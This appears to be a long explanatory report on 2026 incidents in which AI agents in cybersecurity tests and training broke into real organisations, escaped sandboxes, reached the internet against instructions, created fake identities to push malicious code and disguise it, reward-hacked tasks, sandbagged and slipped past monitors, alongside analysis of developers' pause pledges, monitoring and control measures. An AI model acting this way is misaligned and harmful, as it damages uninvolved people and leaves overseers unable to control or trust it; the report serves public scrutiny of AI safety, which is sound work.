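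The agreed scope also left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should answer both questions and that this could take weeks or months.

### Breaches in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

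All six runs took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public models, but the tested models had been through their normal safety training.

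| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation |
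| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then took the systems' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

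OpenAI had a very similar case with Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the test, while running with reduced safeguards and connected to the internet by mistake.

### Fake identities in AISI's tests

AISI connected its agents to the internet to see what they could do with the resources of a human attacker, and switched off the developers' classifiers. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

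In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Agents in separate runs also helped each other here. One left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI, the agent in the GPT-5.6 Sol run reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. Apparently, an agent can use what another company's agent leaves behind, even though no one had trained these models to work together across companies.

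AISI's security team spotted unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no system designed to monitor these tests as they ran.

### Misaligned agents or badly contained tests?

Amodei thinks the Hugging Face attack is a warning that a more capable swarm of agents, if similarly misaligned, could cause catastrophic damage. Writing in September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last.

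If this is right, we would expect agents to break rules in well-designed tests and everyday work too, and to do more damage as they become more capable, even if they break rules no more often.

The other explanation is that the incidents resulted mostly from how developers ran the tests. Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, although it said the distinction wasn't sharp. OpenAI accepted that its agents' behaviour was misaligned but called the attack the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". If this explanation is right, incidents should occur mostly where a task is broken or a test is poorly sealed, and should become rare once developers fix those problems.

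Much of the evidence fits the containment explanation. The 198 unsolved tasks were only 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic gave Claude false information about where it was. AISI never told its agents how they could use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. OpenAI also found that its agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software from its products.

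That last result is probably the best argument for the containment explanation, but it comes from OpenAI's preliminary experiments on a test the company designed after the attack. A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents together, since it took only one agent to start the message board. The reduction would cut the number of agents on a board from 1,200 to roughly 12.

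Other facts are harder to explain by poor containment alone. OpenAI closed one way out in early July, and its agents found another within about a day of restarting. Agents joined the attack though they recognised it was out of scope, and Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Some of AISI's agents broke the rules even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

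In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common in the one run for which OpenAI reported a trend. OpenAI had unintentionally been teaching the model to look for a way around whatever blocked a task.

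OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. If some broken tasks are a normal part of training agents, developers can't treat the behaviour those tasks encourage as a rare accident. This weakens a reply that a defender of the containment explanation could make, that these particular training tasks were faulty too and OpenAI should fix them.

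Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI concluded that its agent deceived people to finish its assigned task. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), a post on his blog, Schneier on Security. A genie in a story grants a wish in a way the person never wanted. This behavior is still misalignment, because the developers did not intend their agents to complete the task whatever the effect on others, and it can do as much harm as a hostile aim would.

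Amodei's forecast of a persistent botnet goes further than the evidence from July. The agents were looking for clues about a grader, and their attack faded once its coordinators' runs ended. But a week later, agents running on another model picked up keys from the first group, so other agents can use what a swarm leaves behind after it ends. Nobody has established whether agents are becoming more or less likely to act outside their instructions. Of the three Anthropic models involved, only the newest stopped without being told to, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three separate incidents.

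The most useful evidence would come from everyday work with safeguards switched on, and there is a little of it. OpenAI has described a model built for long tasks that it withdrew from internal use after several incidents. In one, the model exploited blind spots in the system that checked its actions, taking steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved. In another, it found many stuck processes and issued a command to end every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it ran. These incidents happened during ordinary tasks, so they can't be explained by a poorly isolated hacking test.

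OpenAI rebuilt the safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions and let a limited group of staff use the model again. Several weeks later, the company had seen no serious circumvention, according to IT Brief New Zealand. This partly supports the view that better containment works, though a few weeks of limited use is a short trial for a model that had already learned to get around one set of controls.

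## What have developers promised about stopping?

Well before the incidents of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published rules for handling a model that became too dangerous, which included stopping. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if other developers didn't. OpenAI's rule had its first real test that August, when the company found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without human help.

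### How an if-then commitment works

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, called the idea behind these rules an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it delays release or development if it needs more time to build them. Anthropic had already adopted a policy of this kind in 2023.

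For biological weapons, for example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires a response. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological weapon than the tools available in 2021 did. The fixed date matters because every new model would look only slightly more dangerous if it were compared with last month's AI.

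OpenAI can't ask a novice to build the weapon, so it tests how well the model helps with each stage, from the first idea through obtaining the materials to releasing it. Some questions are about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. It decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, then considers the score alongside other evidence.

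If the group finds that the model has reached the threshold, OpenAI has to protect the model's weights from theft and have safeguards against misuse ready before release. If the safeguards aren't good enough, it does not release the model.

The advantage of this approach is that the developer makes the rule before it has a finished model to sell. But the rule still depends on how the developer interprets its own tests. A low score could mean the model is safe, the testers didn't bring out its full ability, or the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The framework therefore treats any single test result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

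### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original September 2023 promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. That promise didn't depend on what other companies did.

Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before 2026. The first version automatically required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. This was probably the original trigger closest to the behaviour of today's agents. In October 2024 Anthropic turned it into a checkpoint that leads only to more testing and faster preparation. It had concluded that models with this ability, at the levels it first had in mind, did not need the stricter safeguards. The same update added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI development.

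Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. Under them, developers of AI that can dramatically accelerate research should make a strong argument that even insiders with full access, including the chief executive, could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

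It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, into one year.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make the same strong argument. It would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

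Neither promise binds Anthropic if several companies are close together and even one competitor has poor safeguards. This could easily happen, given how close the leading US developers are.

The gap may matter soon, because if Claude caused most of the possible doubling in Anthropic's research pace, the company is probably close to or past its own definition of "highly capable". Reaching that level means stronger security work, more monitoring and, if Anthropic heavily redacts its public risk report, a review by outsiders. It means a halt only if one of the two situations applies.

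Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead. Every three to six months, they must publish a risk report explaining whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the same danger anyway, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect some of the directors.

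In August 2026, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was slowing work on Astra at the time, and Axios wrote that Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It also found that lists of required safeguards written years ahead were too rigid. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

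Defenders of the change add that Anthropic was always free to revise its policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. Critics answer that people reasonably understood the promise as unconditional, and that if Anthropic had meant it would pause only if others did, it could have written that in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

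The critics are right about what the old text appeared to promise. A right to amend a policy is different from a condition inside it, and employees, customers and lawmakers had little reason to treat them as the same. Whether keeping the promise would have been wise is a separate question. If Anthropic had paused in 2026 and OpenAI had not, the delay might have done little except change which company was ahead.

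Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause before having to act on it. The case for that change is in tension with Anthropic's account of its own influence. Amodei believes in a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a responsible company because it attracts better recruits and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. If this works, the promise was one of the strongest examples Anthropic could set.

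### OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. Models that reach the High threshold need strong safeguards before release. Those that reach the Critical threshold also need them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. In either case, under the framework, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

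The same rule applies to self-improvement. A model is Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's planned automated AI researcher would not have to be superhuman, but a very successful version could be. OpenAI's research plan is therefore heading towards a point at which its own framework, as currently worded, requires the company to halt unless it has written the missing standard.

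| | Anthropic, version 3.0 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the AI research rule | A model could double the average pace of 2018–2024 | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Response | Security work, monitoring and risk reports; delay only in the two situations above | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
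| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee |
| If a rival moves ahead | The duty to delay can lapse | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires, under conditions |

OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. The clause is still stricter than Anthropic's in one way,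 because it sets a minimum level of safeguards, though that minimum is low if the rival has hardly any.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in monitoring that neither threshold addressed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) said that the company had not been monitoring every use of models with tools in its research. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous.

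OpenAI now requires monitoring of all RL training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inside the model check every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI reviewers. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. It also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together.

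*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers published similar rules in 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and lists the security and safety measures for each. In the February 2025 version, Google said that its adoption of those measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, so its commitment became conditional a year before Anthropic's did.

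In its Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, Meta said it would stop developing a model with a "critical" level of risk that it could not reduce. But a model counted as critical only if it would *uniquely* make a catastrophic scenario possible. This condition could work as a rival clause, though it doesn't mention rivals, because Meta's model would not count as critical if a competitor's model already made the same scenario possible.

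xAI's framework of August 2025 used numbers where the others used descriptions. To be acceptable for release, a model had to lie less than half of the time on an honesty test called MASK. An outsider can run the test and check the result, which is a real advantage over an argument that only the company sees. The limit itself is very lenient, though, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. In all three companies, people inside the company decided whether a model had met the rules.

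### Did OpenAI follow its rule with Astra?

OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

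By 1 September the evidence was stronger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack. When the browser opened a file Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. Astra had also found a way to give an ordinary account full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI declared that the model had reached the Critical threshold and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

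At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests. In tests designed to get around those refusals, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also relied on classifiers and monitored suspicious accounts.

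Other monitors checked for the model acting outside its instructions, and these could also stop harmless work. If the online shop's agent triggered a false alarm while fixing the payment page, the engineer might have to approve the action before the agent continued, or might find that the task had stopped.

The framework allowed OpenAI to release a Critical model with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said Astra's safeguards met this standard. If that judgement was correct, the release complied with the framework.

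OpenAI's actions in the weeks before the release are harder to reconcile with its framework, which requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the necessary safeguards. In August, OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that failed its new security rules, and it reported on 18 August that some training and testing of the model already met them.

OpenAI could answer that Astra became officially Critical only on 1 September, when the safeguards were ready. That reading is possible, but it makes the rule much weaker, because a developer could avoid ever having to halt by delaying the official finding until its safeguards were finished. OpenAI has a better defence in another part of the framework, which requires extra safeguards during development for models that it *expects* to reach Critical. OpenAI added those safeguards, at considerable cost,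 before it was certain that Astra would reach that level.

OpenAI's 2025 framework said that the company expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It is unclear whether it did. OpenAI's 1 September announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. The company's posts about Astra described many new controls but didn't set out a Critical standard that an outsider could compare them with. Missing this step would not have broken a promise, since OpenAI had only said that it "expected" to update the framework.

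The safeguards are also in some doubt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. If a model can undermine its safeguards, the framework requires that the case for releasing it still hold.

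OpenAI argued that Astra would rarely try. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding computer systems in 56% of runs without its normal safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. The first result is stronger evidence, because a model that is better at avoiding monitors might receive fewer flags even if it misbehaves just as often.

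OpenAI seems to have followed the framework's rule about safeguards but not the plainest meaning of its rule about halting. It slowed down substantially and told the public why, which the framework did not guarantee. But OpenAI decided when Astra had crossed the threshold, what the Critical standard was and whether the company had met it, and no outside body had to agree.

### Could anyone tell if a pledge had been broken?

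The companies' newer statements about stopping are shorter than their frameworks and much harder to test. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

An outsider could show that Anthropic had broken this pledge only by first showing that the other developers had slowed down, and no agreed way to verify that exists. The pledge also doesn't specify which companies count. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind paused but a Chinese developer six months behind them did not, Anthropic could argue that the condition had not been met. Even if everyone else's pause were verified, Anthropic could change its mind, because "we expect" is a prediction about its own behaviour. Working verification would still make the pledge much more useful, because everyone would notice if Anthropic were the only company still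 training.

Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible can't be tested in this way, because it depends on what the company believes. Anthropic could continue for as long as it remained optimistic.

On 30 November, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. It called this a commitment that every frontier developer should be willing to make.

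Read literally, the sentence states OpenAI's preference between two outcomes. It doesn't specify how capable a system must be to count as superintelligence, how much control people must keep, or who would judge that they were about to lose it. If the company were wrong about its ability to control such a system, outsiders might see no clear sign of the error until control had been lost, when it would be too late to enforce the pledge. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reported that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said that the details "will matter a lot".

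In the rest of the post, OpenAI makes a slightly more concrete proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on monitorability, meaning how well overseers can tell what a model is doing and why. Monitorability had worsened in Astra, so OpenAI's own recent models might have difficulty meeting this standard.

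Outsiders can most easily check promises about procedure. Anthropic has promised to publish risk reports on a schedule, so anyone can see whether one is late. It has also promised to have a third party review its compliance about once a year and to publish changes to its policy no later than the day they take effect. But the same rules let the board replace a commitment on the day it becomes burdensome, provided the company publishes the new version.

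OpenAI has also started publishing its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the figures are accurate, outsiders can follow how quickly OpenAI's models are improving. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, along with other tests, to set the thresholds, but it has not said at what figure it would stop.

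## What did the pauses of 2026 stop?

OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or delayed parts of their work in 2026, mostly for a few weeks at a time, and most of their other research continued. The table lists the cases in rough order. The last column shows who outside the company could confirm that the work had stopped.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for resuming | Who outside could confirm it |
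|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: long-horizon model, before July | Model got around its restrictions | Staff use of that model | Use of other models | Undisclosed; over several weeks before 20 July | New safeguards do well on replayed incidents | Nobody named |
| OpenAI: RL, July to August | Hugging Face attack | RL on the newest models meant for release | Research that passed new security checks | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | METR and Redwood had staff on site, reviewing something else |
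| OpenAI: largest RL run | Hugging Face attack | The largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place | As above, until 11 August |
| OpenAI: Astra work, from August | Possible Critical cyber ability | Astra and cyber work that failed new security rules | Astra work that met them | Varied by task | Move each task to a more secure environment | The White House knew of the plan |
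| OpenAI: September pause | Agent reached the internet during training | Training, testing and tool use with the most capable models | Possibly pretraining | About six days, or 11 from the incident | Fix the gap and test the system again | Nobody named |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, from 28 September | Researchers' safety concerns | Public release | Possibly internal use | No end date given | Not stated | Anyone can see whether it is on sale |
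| Anthropic: RL and cyber tests, summer | Break-ins during tests | Riskier RL environments; cyber tests of unreleased models | Other RL | Several weeks for most RL | Manual review or better monitoring | Outside testing firms, for their own tests |
| Anthropic: new releases, autumn | Models fell short of its standards | General release of some models | Sale of existing models | Not stated | Meet the standards | Anyone can see what is on sale |
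| Anthropic: pretraining, from November | No incident | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller research projects | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | Embedded evaluators, if they have access |
| Anthropic: trial waiting period | A new model advances the frontier | Its use in capability research | Safety work; use of older models | 14 days per model | The time passes | Embedded evaluators, if they have access |

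### The model OpenAI withdrew from its staff

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the earliest case. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in. It then published a result on GitHub, despite instructions to post only on Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people working on the same benchmark had already copied the method.

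OpenAI withdrew the model while it built new tests and monitoring. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One of these was the command to end every process, which did no harm only because it timed out. In another case, the model had no good reason to get into other OpenAI employees' machines, but tried to and failed.

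OpenAI set this fairly forgiving standard for ending the pause and also decided that the model had met it. The pause was also very narrow. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. It had improved the safeguards around staff's use of one model, but the attack came from test runs that nobody was monitoring.

### After the Hugging Face attack

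OpenAI first responded by halting any run on its research computers in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the rest of the work case by case.

OpenAI's two-week halt to RL applied to its newest models "intended for deployment". But most of the agents in the attack had run on a research model that OpenAI shut down separately. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement whether RL continued on other models it didn't plan to release.

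OpenAI delayed its largest planned RL run for longer, and in the meantime did smaller training runs and tests to get more evidence that its models would behave as intended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this work was still going on when the company announced the pause on 18 August. At a briefing that day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company also wanted to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

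OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold. If the hold on the large run began when the company traced the attack, it lasted 39 days. Four days after the restart, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. By then, the company was apparently already training a later version.

OpenAI applied the stop to Astra work task by task. A task could resume once staff had moved it to a more secure environment, and they gave priority to safety and alignment research. This avoids one drawback of a general halt, which stops safety research along with everything else.

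A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release. This confirms what OpenAI told the government, but not that any work stopped. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the pause. Nobody outside the company knew the original planned release date, so outsiders can't tell how late the release was.

### How the September pause began and ended

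The widest pause of the year followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run found a route to the internet and used it to question an outside chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI's August rule for the most serious alerts allowed 30 minutes.

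OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company made this decision on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites.

OpenAI's wording could mean that it stopped all training, or only training in which models use tools, which normally excludes pretraining. When OpenAI ended the pause, it announced that RL training and internal use had resumed, so pretraining may never have stopped.

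OpenAI decided not to resume training the model whose agent had reached the internet, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". Since the reward signal was already correct, OpenAI couldn't solve the problem by correcting it. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer abandoning a training run instead of delaying it.

The pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's count of 11 days, which starts with the incident on 20 September, but the wider halt lasted about six days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened.

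OpenAI had said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its systems for monitoring runs and shutting them down. It also barred internet access for frontier-model training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

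These tests are good evidence that even a short pause can be useful, because without the pause OpenAI might have kept training in an environment with those flaws. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is less reassuring, because the agents in July had kept searching for days and so didn't need a trivial route.

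The repairs had little outside confirmation. On 22 October, METR and Redwood published a review of OpenAI's monitoring, but it covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July. Each organisation had sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. The researchers found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

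On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halt kept the model from customers, but OpenAI's staff may have been free to use it for research on its successor once internal use of frontier models resumed in October.

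### Anthropic's summer pauses

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused some work too. After the break-ins it had found in July, it stopped external cyber tests of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also kept unreleased models out of its riskier RL environments, which are sets of tasks and the software in which a model attempts them. Axios reported that most RL had resumed by the announcement, but that some environments would stay closed until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated their monitoring tools.

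A developer that closes only its risky environments can keep training a model to write code in a sealed environment while staff rebuild one that simulates a hacking target. This disrupts training much less than halting all RL, but the developer has to know in advance which environments are risky. OpenAI's September incident happened during a search task, in an environment that was supposed to have no access to the live internet.

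Outsiders could see very little of this at the time. In mid-August, Anthropic argued that its models' growing abilities did not require an immediate pause. By then it had probably already closed some of its RL environments. This didn't contradict its argument, because it had closed them in response to its agents' unauthorised actions and the weaknesses of its test systems. But anyone following the news would have thought that only OpenAI had paused.

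Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", for the pauses, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). One of them, Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked the companies to act "proactively" next time, before any "absurd loss of control events".

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

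Anthropic's delay of pretraining, announced on 30 November, came closer to what Roon wanted. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how the company was raising its standards. Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing outside software with its own. It was also assessing whether major new algorithms were safe and monitorable before using them in training. It had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

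Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the six-week delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company is satisfied. However, Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have nearly the same access as an employee. They should be able to see whether pretraining has started, if the company allows it.

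Anthropic held back from general release models that had not met the standards it wanted for more capable models, according to Sambad English, and it separately limited internal use of one model while testing continued. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted that the company had kept releasing other models in recent months. It announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, only three weeks before Amodei's essay, and doing so probably made it easier to hold other models back.

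The 14-day wait is meant to give researchers time to examine a new model before it helps to build the next one. If Anthropic trained four models a year that advanced the frontier, its capability researchers would spend eight weeks of that year using the previous model, losing only the improvement from one model to the next. Amodei's proposal for legislation would start with a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

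Two weeks may also be too short to find the most important problems. OpenAI's tests missed the failures of its long-horizon model, which appeared only during internal use. An agent that spends days on each task can finish only a few tasks in two weeks, though Anthropic can run many copies at once. Safety researchers working with the new model during the wait might also notice problems the tests missed.

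### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI wrote in August that its stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei wrote of "costly delays" and said Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Neither statement includes a figure for the loss, so lost time is the easiest measure to compare.

Six weeks is a substantial delay when the competitor is another US company, as Amodei says. It would use up about half of a three-month lead. Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind, so six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of that gap. One of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a general pause is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But by his own figures, Anthropic could wait considerably longer than six weeks without losing the lead to China, and other US companies would still be ahead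 even if Anthropic fell behind.

OpenAI's research figures suggest that its summer pauses set the company back less than "great cost and delays" implies. Its largest RL run was on hold for most of August, yet its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person that month. Extra computing power may explain part of that, and some of the chips meant for the large run may have gone to smaller experiments. The delay clearly didn't halt research, but it was still a loss, because a large run can reveal things that small ones don't.

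Anthropic appears to have given up more by moving staff. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before going back to its old work. The larger group it began moving in November included some of its senior technical leaders.

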